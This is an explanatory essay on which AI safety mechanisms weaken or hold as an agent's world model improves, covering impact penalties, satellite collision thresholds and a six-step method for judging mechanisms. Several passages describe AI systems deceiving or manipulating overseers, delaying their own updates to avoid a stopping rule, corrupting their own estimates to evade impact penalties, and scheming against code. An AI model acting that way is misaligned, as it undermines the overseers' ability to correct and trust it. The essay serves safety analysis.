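# Which AI safety mechanisms weaken, and which hold, as an agent's world model improves

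## What a world model is and how safety mechanisms come to depend on it

A world model is the part of an AI agent that predicts what will happen, including what would follow from each action the agent could take. Engineers care about world models because an agent that predicts well can plan well. World models also matter for safety because many of the penalties and rules researchers have proposed for keeping agents from doing harm depend on something the agent supplies, such as a forecast, a degree of confidence, or a concept it learned in training. When the world model improves, that input changes, and the rule can start behaving differently even though nobody has edited it. Some rules work better as a result, while others stop having any effect.

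### Agents, goals, models and mechanisms

A household robot that clears the dinner table is an *agent*, a system that receives observations and selects actions. Its *goal* is a condition on how events should go, in this case that every dish ends up in the dishwasher and the machine then starts. Its *policy* is the rule that turns its observations and goal into a next action. Its world model is whatever inside it carries information such as the fact that it drops one in five wet glasses it lifts by the rim.

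*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) distinguishes a policy from a world model in terms of probabilities. A policy is a distribution over actions, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, given the history $h_t$ of observations and actions and the task $g$. The environment has transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the chance of each next state given the current state and action. A world model, in the sense that matters most for safety, is a learned approximation of these probabilities. Zhu warns that people use the term loosely, applying it also to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. A world model also doesn't have to be a separate component. Developers train a language model mainly to predict the next word, but the text describes many actions and their consequences, so the language model may contain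 an implicit world model that nobody designed and that can't be opened as a separate file.

A *safety mechanism* is any term, rule or procedure that designers add to an agent to prevent harm, as opposed to the task they give it. Suppose the robot gains 2 points for carrying all the glasses in one trip instead of two, and loses 50 points times the predicted probability of breaking one. Two trips are safe, but a single trip actually breaks a glass 20% of the time. If a crude model predicts 2%, the penalty is 1 point and the robot makes the single trip. If a better model predicts 20%, the same formula with the same weights gives a penalty of 10 points, and the robot makes two trips.

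That penalty depends on a *predicted outcome*. A mechanism can also depend on the robot's *confidence*, such as a rule that makes it stop and ask its owner whenever it assigns less than 90% probability to its best guess about whether an object is rubbish. Or it can depend on a *learned concept*, such as a filter that blocks the arm whenever the internal variable that engineers have matched to "medicine" becomes active. Many protections use none of these inputs. For example, a current limiter in the arm's motor works the same however well the robot predicts.

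### Accuracy, representation and planning power

Saying that a newer robot "understands the kitchen better" could mean that any of three things has improved. *Predictive accuracy* is how closely the model's forecasts match what happens. *Representation* is the set of internal variables in which the model encodes what it has learned. *Planning power* is how well the agent searches for good sequences of actions, and how wide a range of actions it can search. A bigger training run tends to change all three at once, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which change broke a safety mechanism.

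A robot's options can grow without its forecasts improving, as when a longer arm lets it reach the top shelf. Its forecasts can also improve while its options stay the same, for example after it watches the same family for a month.

Accuracy and representation are harder to separate by thought alone, but two experiments on planetary orbits show the difference. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where the planets would go next fitted new data with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. They then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational force on each planet, which should be easy for a system that already encodes Newton's mechanics. The force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula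 to summarise them, they got a different and nonsensical law of gravity for each of five samples of solar systems.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of this failure to the way Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which gives the network no indication that neighbouring bins are close together. They switched to continuous coordinates and then varied how many past positions the network received. They tested what it had encoded with probes, which are simple readouts fitted to a network's internal activity. With two past positions, the probes recovered the gravitational force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) and the shape of the orbit's ellipse less well (about 0.9). With 100 past positions, they recovered the ellipse better (about 0.998) than the force (about 0.9), and the networks made better predictions than those given two.

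An engineer who had built a constraint on the "force" variable would therefore have had a worse signal in the more accurate network. Liu and colleagues worked in a toy domain and changed by hand what past information the network could use. Their result shows that accuracy can rise while the signal for a particular variable weakens, but it is not evidence of how often this happens when a laboratory simply trains a larger model on more data.

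### Why a more capable agent should have a better model

An agent that makes long plans needs accurate forecasts, and the simplest argument for this is that errors compound. If each step of a plan independently goes as forecast 95% of the time, all 20 steps of a 20-step plan go as forecast about 36% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure is about 82%.

This leaves open whether an agent that never explicitly plans needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it does not, because the world can serve as its own model, and engineers have since built capable "model-free" agents that learn a policy directly. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that a broad class of agents must contain a world model.

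Their theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. Every state must be reachable from every other, and the agent sees the state in full and follows a deterministic policy. Goals are sequences of sub-goals, or either-or combinations of such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the length of its longest sequence, so "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher" has depth 2. The agent is competent in the following sense: for every goal up to depth $n$, its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best chance any policy could achieve. Write $p$ for the true probability that a given action leads from one given state to another. Under these assumptions the policy alone determines an estimate $\hat p$ of it, with

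$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof extracts the estimate by offering the agent bets. For example, a robot that will lift a wet glass 100 times can choose between the goals "at most $r$ lifts succeed" and "more than $r$ lifts succeed", and its first action commits it to one of them. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal, so as $r$ rises from 0, the robot switches from "more than $r$" to "at most $r$". If each lift succeeds with probability 0.7, it switches at $r = 70$, and an observer can infer the probability to be roughly 0.7 from the robot's choices alone. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which is why $\delta$ appears in the bound.

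The bound can be too loose to guarantee that an agent models rare events. With $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 51, the error for an event with probability 0.5 is at most about 0.105, and at depth 201 this limit halves to 0.053. For an event with probability 0.01, the limit at depth 51 is 0.021, about twice the event's probability. An agent could therefore meet the competence condition and still have a model in which a one-in-a-hundred accident never happens. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare transitions. This is a problem for safety because many penalties are meant to prevent rare accidents.

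The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only results one step ahead. Such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities, because it needs to know only which action is best, not how good that action is. World models become necessary when goals have several steps.

Richens and colleagues tested how much of their result survives when its assumptions fail, using a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and giving agents increasing amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the guarantee did not apply. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ was the depth of goal the agent could handle with low average failure. Later proofs relax the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes,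 2026) extends the result to agents that randomise and to environments they see only in part. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces competence on every goal with competence on average. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that must work out which environment they are in. If two kitchens look alike at the sink but call for different actions there, a robot that does well in both must remember something that tells them apart.

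The theorem's limits matter as much as its result for judging safety mechanisms. It shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Nor does it show how the agent represents the information, so two agents could yield the same transition probabilities while encoding them in quite different variables. The recovery procedure can also understate an agent's knowledge, because an agent that plans poorly may fail at goals that its world model would support.

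There is a further gap, and it concerns which parts of the world the model covers.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent that chooses actions from the current state alone cannot keep any fixed failure bound across goals of unlimited depth. This is not very surprising, because sequences of sub-goals generally require memory, which these agents lack. More usefully, the paper also bounds the error in an agent's world model one transition at a time, using only goals that depend on that transition. An agent can therefore have an accurate model of the steps it relies on and a wrong model of everything else. However, certifying the bound for a transition requires knowing that transition's true probability.

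Nayebi points out that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will distinguish states its goals never test. So as the table-clearing robot becomes more capable, we have good reason to expect it to get better at predicting what happens to the glasses, but much less reason to expect it to get better at predicting whether the clatter will wake a child upstairs. Side effects are by definition outside the goal, so a mechanism meant to limit them may rely on the parts of the world model that improve least as the agent gets better at its task.

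### Context change

Designers mostly see a mechanism at work during training and testing. A *context change* is a shift in what the agent knows or can do that makes a mechanism fail after it worked in training. Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that goes from beneficial to harmful as it becomes more capable, even though it still makes decisions the same way. In the entry's example, programmers reward an AI for producing smiles. While the AI is weak, it can produce them only by being helpful, but later it can also do so by administering heroin.

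The entry's notation keeps knowledge and options apart. Let $V$ stand for what people value, with 0 marking the outcome of never running the system, and let $U$ stand for what the agent optimises. At an early time $t$ the agent has beliefs $P_t$ and a set of available policies $\Pi_1$; at a later time $u$ it has beliefs $P_u$ and a wider set $\Pi_2$. Write $\pi_t$ and $\pi_u$ for the policies that score best on $U$ at each time. The harmful shift is

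$$\mathbb E_{P_t}[V \mid \pi_t] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb E_{P_u}[V \mid \pi_u] < 0.$$

Arbital mainly emphasizes the wider set of policies. But the agent's beliefs also change, and that can flip the sign even if $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are identical, because the agent chooses a policy by predicting what each one will do.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI alignment, gives such an example, in which designers penalise an agent for the number of things it affects. In training, the agent's causal model is small, so most actions appear to leave most of the world untouched, and the penalty steers the agent towards plans with few side effects. Later the agent acquires a more accurate model, in which every action has some influence on nearly everything in its future. The penalty then reaches its maximum for every action and no longer favours one over another. An agent that was safe in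 training thus becomes unsafe in use because its causal model has grown.

The Alignment Forum's copy of the entry, *context disaster*, adds another case in which the agent simply considers more hypotheses. A system that weighs explanations of the world by their simplicity behaves sensibly while it considers only ordinary ones. Once it also considers hypotheses about vastly larger universes, tiny probabilities of enormous effects start to dominate its decisions.

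These thought experiments don't estimate how often real systems fail this way, but they bear on what John Danaher has called the safety test objection, which holds that rigorous testing in a constrained environment should reveal whether an AI is safe before anyone releases it. Arbital's reply is that test results support conclusions about behavior after release only to the extent that the two settings are alike. Part of the worry is deception, where an agent that can predict its overseers behaves well until they can no longer correct it. In Yudkowsky's case, the penalty would have passed an early test without any deception, because it did work while the causal model was small.

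## How to judge whether a mechanism survives a better model

We can often work out in advance how a mechanism will behave with a better world model, using the six steps below, though tests on today's agent can't settle the question. Garrabrant (2018) gave the idea behind these steps its usual name in *Robustness to Scale*, a post calling for AI designs that keep working, or at least fail gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change.

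Garrabrant described three kinds of robustness. A design is robust to *scaling up* if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being too weak to do something. It is robust to *scaling down* if its safety doesn't depend on the AI being capable enough. Garrabrant's example is a system that predicts which actions humans would approve of and takes only those. It behaves as intended if its predictions are perfect, but small errors can compound as it combines many predicted humans, until it pursues what looks like a random goal. A design is robust to *relative scale* if its safety doesn't depend on its parts having similar capabilities. If one part suggests plans and another checks them for flaws, a suggester that improves faster may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

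A commenter, adamShimi, doubted that relative scale is as fundamental as the other two, because parts trained in the same way have no general reason to differ much in power. That seems right for parts that do the same job, but the same training could improve different jobs, such as proposing a plan and finding its flaw, at different speeds. Another reader objected that the standard itself might lead someone to discard a promising idea that doesn't scale, when others could have repaired it. Garrabrant's standard allows for this, since he accepts that people may have to depend on designs that are not very robust, as long as they know this and are careful not to push them too far. So it is worth finding out how far a mechanism holds and what happens when it fails, not just whether it passes.

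### Step 1: Write down what the mechanism takes from the agent

For example, a warehouse robot might stop whenever it predicts a collision risk above 1% (an invented figure) for its next trip. The mechanism takes one probability per trip from the robot's world model and checks only whether it exceeds 1%.

A crude model gives every trip a risk of 0.5%, so the robot never stops. A better model gives 95% of trips a risk of 0.1% and the other 5% a risk of 8.1%. The average is the same:

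$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 8.1\% = 0.5\%.$$

The rule is far more useful with the better model because the crude model, though right on average, did not distinguish riskier trips from safer ones. Over 10,000 trips, the robot with the crude model has about 50 collisions. With the better model, it stops on 500 trips that would have produced about 40 of those collisions, and has about 10 on the other 9,500.

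Naming the kind of improvement also helps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues in Arbital's *Scalable AI control* that AI isn't moving along a single spectrum of capability, so it only makes sense to ask whether a technique scales to handle a particular kind of progress. For the robot, a better map and a faster motor are different kinds of progress, and the faster motor may make the robot's old risk predictions wrong.

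### Step 2: Replace the model with a perfect one

Suppose the robot's model is perfect, and that every collision depends on facts a model could learn. Each trip then has a predicted collision risk of either 0% or 100%. The robot stops on the 50 trips that would have ended in a collision and completes all the others. Yudkowsky's penalty on the number of things an agent affects fails the same check, because under a perfect model every action gets the maximum penalty.

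*Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2020) gives the reason for starting with an impossible agent. Data and computing power are growing quickly, so problems that better prediction would solve are easy compared with those that would remain even if prediction were perfect. *Unbounded analysis* similarly argues that anyone who can't say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what the solution has to do.

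A commenter on johnswentworth's post pointed out that some failures appear only in the limit and may be quirks of one idealised algorithm. johnswentworth agreed that a problem with one algorithm needn't be a hard problem, because designers can use a different one. A failure at this step should therefore count against a mechanism only if it would follow from any sufficiently accurate model.

Two well-known versions of this check change more than the model. Garrabrant suggests imagining that whatever the AI optimises is maximised. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, goes further with the *Omni Test*, which supposes that the AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. Both are good at revealing problems, but less good at showing which change causes them. For example, an all-powerful warehouse robot might disable its stopping rule, which would not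 tell us whether better risk estimates help. It is cleaner to perfect the model first while holding the agent's options fixed, then widen the options.

### Step 3: Check the path in between

A mechanism that works with both a crude model and a perfect one can still fail with the models in between, which are the ones people will use. Garrabrant expects partly scaled-up versions of AI systems to occur, so checking only the two extremes isn't enough. *Unbounded analysis* itself warns that results from unrealistic setups may not carry over to realistic ones.

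Satellite operators already use a rule much like the warehouse robot's. They compute the probability that two objects will collide and consider moving a satellite if it is too high. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, worked out what happens to this rule as tracking data get better or worse. Let $R$ be the combined radius of the two objects and $S$ the standard deviation of the error in their estimated separation, taken to be equal in both directions. If the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of collision is

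$$P_{\max} = 1 - e^{-R^2/2S^2},$$

and no other estimate gives a higher one. When $S$ is ten times $R$, this maximum is 0.5%. The analyst will then be at least 99.5% confident of a miss even if the objects are about to hit each other, and a 1% threshold like the robot's would never trigger.

One group at NASA used a much lower threshold for high-risk encounters, $4.4 \times 10^{-4}$, or about 1 in 2,300. The chance that a threshold $\tau$ detects a head-on collision is approximately $1 - 2\tau(S/R)^2$ until this reaches zero. Balch and colleagues put the detection rate at 91.2% when $S/R$ is 10 and 64.8% when it is 20. The rate is zero when $S/R$ is above 33.74. For two objects with a combined radius of five metres, the rule can't detect a collision until the error falls below about 170 metres, and errors are usually hundreds of metres.

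For objects that are going to miss, the path has a bump in it. Suppose the estimated miss distance stays at $5R$ while the tracking improves. The formula that Balch and colleagues use gives these probabilities:

| Tracking error, $S/R$ | Computed collision probability | Above NASA's threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0.002% | No |
| 20 | 0.12% | Yes |
| 3.5 | 1.5% | Yes |
| 1.6 | 0.2% | Yes |
| Close to 0 | Close to 0% | No |

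An operator who cut the error from 160 to 20 would start getting alarms about an encounter that had looked safe, and might conclude that the upgrade had done harm. With still better tracking, the alarms would stop, this time for good reason. Someone who checked only the perfect model would miss these changes.

The size of each improvement can also matter. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, including extreme or sudden growth in capability. They judged four techniques vulnerable to such growth and two not, and left one unclear. The four don't all fail for the same reason. Training on human ratings breaks down once the AI is so capable that people can no longer tell whether its answers are good. Weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger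 model, is meant to work at any level of capability, but a large jump between generations may leave today's system too weak to supervise the next one. Such a technique could survive many small improvements and then fail at a large one. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than experiments.

### Step 4: Ask whether the agent can foresee its own learning

An agent that expects a better model can also act before receiving it. Suppose the warehouse robot is scored only on completed deliveries and knows that an update will sort its trips by risk. Over 10,000 trips with the new model, it would lose 500 deliveries by stopping and save about 40 by avoiding collisions. The robot therefore has a reason to postpone the update if it can, even though the stopping rule itself passes steps 2 and 3.

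### Step 5: Ask whether failure is dangerous or merely useless

Christiano gives two examples of techniques he classes as unscalable. In the first, a user trains an AI by pressing a button that delivers reward. This works while the AI can earn reward only by being helpful, but a more capable AI may manipulate, deceive or threaten the user to get the button pressed. In the second, a car learns to copy an expert driver. Humans take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car copies this needless delay however good its learning system becomes. The first failure is much more dangerous, because the second only makes the car perform worse than a better design could.

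Designers can often choose which way a mechanism fails. The *Omni Test* page recommends narrow lists of permitted plans over lists of forbidden ones. If a better model uncovers a strange new plan, a list of permitted plans blocks it until somebody approves it, but a list of forbidden plans blocks it only if somebody thought of it in advance. For satellites, Balch and colleagues similarly recommend drawing a region of uncertainty around each object's estimated position and manoeuvring whenever the regions overlap. Poor tracking makes the regions larger, so the operator wastes fuel on needless manoeuvres instead of missing real collisions.

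A mechanism that fails by becoming useless protects people only while somebody is willing to put up with it, and people may remove it. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what people must give up to make a system safe. Their example is a proposal to build only AI at the level of 2010. Those systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because too many people want something better. Similarly, an operator who has carried out a hundred needless manoeuvres will be tempted to loosen the rule that required them.

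### Step 6: Ask what no model could predict

Step 2 assumed that a perfect model would foresee every collision. This is true only if all the uncertainty is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from imperfect knowledge and better data or a better model would remove it. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from randomness in the events themselves, so it would remain even with a perfect model. Balch and colleagues illustrate the difference with two satellites on a certain collision course. If one fires a badly controlled thruster in a random direction, the spread of possible paths widens and a collision becomes less likely. Recomputing the original paths with worse data also widens the spread, but the satellites are still on course to collide.

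Suppose the 0.1% risk on ordinary warehouse trips comes from people stepping into the aisle at random. Even a perfect model would predict 0.1% for those trips, so the robot would never stop for them, and about 10 collisions in every 10,000 trips would remain. Better prediction can't prevent these collisions, although slower driving might.

A mechanism that works only because the agent doesn't know something is more worrying, though it can sometimes survive a better model. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* points out that even an AI equal to 10 trillion unusually smart people, each working at 100 times human speed, would not know everything. For example, a warehouse manager might inspect some of the loads a robot packs. If the manager chooses them by rolling dice after the robot has packed them, a better model of the manager won't help the robot cheat. A better model probably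 will help if the manager picks loads "at random" by habit.

It is hard to know in advance which of these situations applies. The *Omni Test* page therefore advises against making an agent's safety depend on guesses about what the agent can't find out. Such guesses can still support a second line of defence. For example, an agent designed not to want unapproved communication channels could also run inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case the design fails.

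Some current safety arguments rest partly on what a model cannot do. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety case for a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Part of this one is the claim that the agent can't deliberately sabotage a company's code because it lacks the necessary ability to scheme. According to the safety case, harmful scheming would require both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic *situational awareness*, meaning the agent's knowledge of its own circumstances. A better world model could supply that awareness, and the argument would then rest only on the lack of stealth. The paper also lists the objection that a misaligned AI might do harm without situational awareness. According to its notes, any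 future version is expected to drop the inability argument, which seems right because the next model may falsify the premise.

### The four verdicts

A verdict is only useful if it names the improvement it covers, since a mechanism can gain from better predictions and still fail when the agent acquires new options. For a given improvement in the world model, with the rule itself unchanged, there are four possibilities:

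- **Weakens:** the mechanism prevents less harm than before. Yudkowsky's penalty is an example.
- **Strengthens:** the mechanism prevents more harm, or the same harm at less cost. The warehouse robot's stopping rule does this.
- **Changes direction:** the mechanism gets worse over one range of improvement and better over another. For satellites that are going to miss, better tracking first adds false alarms and then removes them.
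- **Unaffected:** the mechanism takes nothing from the world model that the improvement changes, as with the current limiter in a robot's motor.

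## Penalties on changes to the predicted state of the world

An *impact penalty* lowers an agent's score according to how much the agent changes the world, so designers don't have to list every possible harm. An AI told to make paperclips could make a few thousand, but if it took over a country to make billions, the penalty would outweigh the gain. The agent has to know the size of a change before it acts, so it uses its world model to predict it.

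### The difference an AI makes

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's overall score as

$$U = u - \mu R.$$

Here $u$ is the score for the task, $R$ measures impact, and $\mu$ is the weight on impact. $u$ is meant to have a maximum that the AI can approach fairly easily, so that no gain on the task could justify an enormous impact.

Measuring impact also requires a *baseline*, a course of events to compare against. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the AI never turns on. To give that world a real probability, they would send the "on" signal along a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, the AI should keep the world given $X$ close to the world given $\neg X$.

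Atom by atom, the two worlds can never match, since only one of them contains a running AI. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose *coarse-graining*, which treats two worlds as the same if they agree on a long list of variables. They suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions of others. The hope is that no AI could gain great power without disturbing at least some of them. If $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one possible measure is

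$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|,$$

the largest change that the AI's presence makes to the probability of any one combination of values.

With accurate predictions, this formula can give a small change a much higher score than it gives a large change when predictions are poor. Suppose the list has only 20 yes-or-no variables and the AI considers all of the roughly one million combinations equally likely. A plan that seizes control of ten variables leaves about 1,000 combinations possible, so $R$ is only about 0.001. If the AI could predict all 20 variables perfectly, changing a single one would give $R = 1$, the highest possible value. Adding up the changes in each variable separately would give 5 for the seizure and 1 for the single change, which at least puts them in the right order.

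Armstrong gave a reason for the stricter rule while discussing his 2012 post *The mathematics of reduced impact*. He wanted one disturbed variable to count as much as a thousand, just as a guard should take one broken camera seriously even if all the others show no intruder.

Armstrong and Levinstein also considered measuring impact by how easily someone could detect it. If a 19th-century Londoner left no trace whatsoever, that person probably had very little impact. So they imagine an ideal reasoner that examines a random share of the facts about the world, perhaps 50 years after the AI's launch. They ask how large the share must be before the evidence favours "on" over "off", or the reverse, by more than 10 to 1. An AI that has reorganised the planet leaves traces everywhere, so a tiny sample gives it away. (As printed, their formula sets $R$ equal to this share, which would reward an AI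 for being easy to detect. The penalty needs to rise as the share falls.)

This measure requires the agent to estimate what a much better reasoner would conclude. A reasoner that starts with only rough background knowledge would struggle to find the few traces a harmless AI leaves, but one that starts with a detailed picture of the whole world might detect even a harmless AI from a handful of facts, because small disturbances would have spread almost everywhere in 50 years. The measure would then no longer separate harmless AIs from dangerous ones.

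### Why poor prediction helps

The weather is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow until they change which storms occur. Even an AI that does almost nothing will eventually change the weather, and Armstrong and Levinstein don't want this to count. They make the same point about a very close election. An AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, and partly because of this the voter chooses Alice, who wins. The AI could not have foreseen the result, so its forecast of Alice's chances was about the same with either breakfast, and $R$ barely changes.

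They add in a footnote that an AI's limitations make coarse-graining easier. If the AI has trouble predicting an event, its two probabilities for it are likely to be close together, which helps separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. So the penalty works partly because of the agent's ignorance, and we should ask how much the agent could learn before this protection disappears.

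Paul Christiano's argument in the 2012 discussion suggests that it would have to learn a great deal. He compared a hurricane to an XOR of a million events, meaning that it occurs if an odd number of them do. If even one of the events is a fair coin toss, changing another leaves the chance of a hurricane at 50%. More generally, suppose the agent has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong about each of $n$ other events. Changing one event then shifts its predicted probability of a hurricane by $(1-2\varepsilon)^n$. With a million events, this gives:

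| Chance of error about each event | Shift in the predicted probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.0000002% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 14% |
| 1 in 10 million | about 82% |

The protection is almost complete until the agent knows nearly everything about the storm's causes, and then it disappears suddenly. Real storms are much easier to predict than an XOR, at least a few days ahead, so the table shows only the general pattern.

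Another commenter, wedrifid, pointed out that an AI can also affect the world through people. Suppose researchers ask an AI whether a computer program ever halts, and a "yes" would prove a theorem that leads to a new energy technology. The AI might foresee that its answer matters enormously, and that refusing to answer would reveal to the researchers how much was at stake. Its inability to predict where the air molecules will go offers no protection in this case.

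### When every action touches everything

Yudkowsky's penalty depends on how many things an agent affects. Once the agent's causal model is accurate enough, every action gets the maximum penalty, because even a switching transistor moves electrons whose influence spreads to everything a signal could reach. The penalty then lowers every action's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which action scores highest.

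Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gentle plan earns $u = 10$ and changes 1 of 10 variables, while a destructive plan earns $u = 11$ and changes 8. Doing nothing scores 0, and $R$ is the share of variables changed. In a finer model, both plans change every variable, so $R = 1$ for each.

| Model | $\mu$ | Gentle plan | Destructive plan | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 5 | 9.5 | 7 | Gentle |
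| Fine | 5 | 5 | 6 | Destructive |
| Coarse | 12 | 8.8 | 1.4 | Gentle |
| Fine | 12 | −2 | −1 | Nothing |

With the coarse model, the agent chooses the gentle plan for any $\mu$ between about 1.4 and 100, so the designers don't need to set $\mu$ precisely. With the fine model, no value of $\mu$ makes the agent choose the gentle plan. Below 11 it chooses the destructive plan, and above 11 it does nothing.

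The obvious way to set $\mu$ in practice is to start with a very high value and lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the AI might go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and this happens in the fine model. An operator whose upgraded agent has stopped working would naturally lower $\mu$, and the first plan the agent carried out would be the destructive one. Instead of lowering $\mu$, Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting chosen effects from $R$, such as the content of a single message, though the message could then be dangerous.

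The last row of the table also depends on inaction carrying no penalty. If the agent counts the effects of its own running hardware, doing nothing gets the maximum penalty too, and the destructive plan scores highest at every $\mu$. Partly for this reason, Armstrong and Levinstein would put the AI in a sealed box, so that a world with an idle AI looks like a world without one. They rely on the penalty, rather than the box, to restrain the AI.

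Measuring the size of effects rather than their number doesn't necessarily help. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats Armstrong's example of an AI that realises its actions have put the Earth very slightly off balance, which will noticeably shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing every human would be trivial compared with this shift. The problem would not arise if the AI's model covered only the next century. Naiff and Goel conclude that designers must specify which changes matter to people, so impact penalties lose some of the simplicity that made them attractive.

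### Counting only foreseeable effects

The usual fix is to penalise only the changes the agent can foresee. In his 2012 post, Armstrong distinguished two similar calculations. The agent can forecast the world with and without the AI and compare the two forecasts, or it can directly forecast how different the two worlds will be. He recommended comparing the forecasts because chaos can make the two worlds very different even when the forecasts are nearly the same.

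Suppose a hurricane will hit exactly one of 100 towns, and the agent has no idea which, whether or not the AI is on. Each town has a 1% chance in both forecasts, so a penalty on the difference between the forecasts is zero. But if the AI's presence reshuffles the weather completely, there is a 99% chance that the hurricane hits a different town than it would have with the AI off. A penalty on the expected difference between the worlds is therefore almost maximal, even if the AI has done nothing except run. The two penalties are easy to confuse. Naiff and Goel say that impact should mean predictable impact, yet one of their own formulas averages the difference between the worlds.

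For any event $A$, the two calculations are related by

$$|P(A \mid X) - P(A \mid \neg X)| \;\le\; P(A \text{ occurs in exactly one of the two worlds}).$$

The two sides differ only because the agent cannot predict perfectly. If it could, every probability on the left would be 0 or 1 and the two sides would be equal, so comparing forecasts only postpones the problem.

Armstrong accepted that if an AI could predict the butterfly effect on even one of the listed variables, it would do nothing. He therefore wanted variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances but predictably to large ones. A stock index might not qualify because an AI could foresee how a successful AI project would move it, so he suggested using the index's volatility instead. Choosing variables this way seems a sensible temporary measure, but whoever writes the list has to guess what a future model will be unable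 to predict.

A moral objection to counting only foreseeable effects is that it seems to excuse harm to unknown victims. If a factory AI releases a toxin that will kill one of 1,000 residents, each resident's risk of death rises by only 0.1 percentage points, so a list with one variable per resident hardly registers the release. A variable for total deaths would register it in full, so designers can answer the objection where they think to include the right totals. Where they don't, a better world model can strengthen the penalty, because an agent that can identify the victim will predict a large change for that person. However, the same improvement can ruin the penalty in the case of storms.

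An agent might also try to stay ignorant, because it is penalized only for the effects it predicts. Armstrong and Levinstein consider an AI that modifies the part of itself that estimates probabilities. An AI committed to low impact should have reason to keep those estimates accurate, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive is stronger than in ordinary reward hacking, because a world model that wrongly predicts low impact would let the agent pursue its goals in the real world without penalty. They wrote in 2023 that there was little research on this, or on what happens to a definition of low impact when the world model improves.

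### How far prediction can improve

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that some predictions are impossible for any intelligence, because small errors in measuring the present grow too fast. Its examples include pinball and the weather, which it says nobody can predict more than 10 days ahead. If such limits are firm, a penalty on foreseeable effects could rely on them however much the agent's world model improves.

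Forecasts have been improving steadily, though. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (AFP, published by eNCA, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose three-day hurricane forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The model forecast a week in advance that Hurricane Isaias might form. But an official at the US National Hurricane Center told AFP that an individual model's projections can still change wildly from one run to the next.

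One extra day is useful to forecasters but small compared with the months over which an AI's accidental effects on the weather would spread. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the traditional two-week limit on forecasts to a 1966 study in which errors doubled every five days. At that rate, cutting the initial error to a tenth would add about 17 days. But very small errors grow faster, and the paper cites a 2019 estimate that a tenfold cut would extend skilful forecasts outside the tropics to only about 15 days in total.

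Vonich and Hakim produced forecasts that stayed useful for much longer, 27.5 days, but they used hindsight. They searched for the starting conditions from which GraphCast, an AI weather model, would best reproduce the actual weather of 2020. When they gave starting conditions from the same kind of search to a different model, its error fell by at most 21%, so much of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own errors. Nobody yet knows how to find such starting conditions in advance.

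A better forecaster may not predict large effects from small actions. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that accurate AI weather models lack the butterfly effect in its strict sense, where errors grow faster the smaller they are. The models are still chaotic, but a tiny disturbance takes much longer to matter in them than in physics-based simulations, because the AI models' training data leave out the small, fast processes through which errors spread. In tests of one model, Pangu-Weather, the version that steps forward 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps showed much more butterfly-like error growth, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

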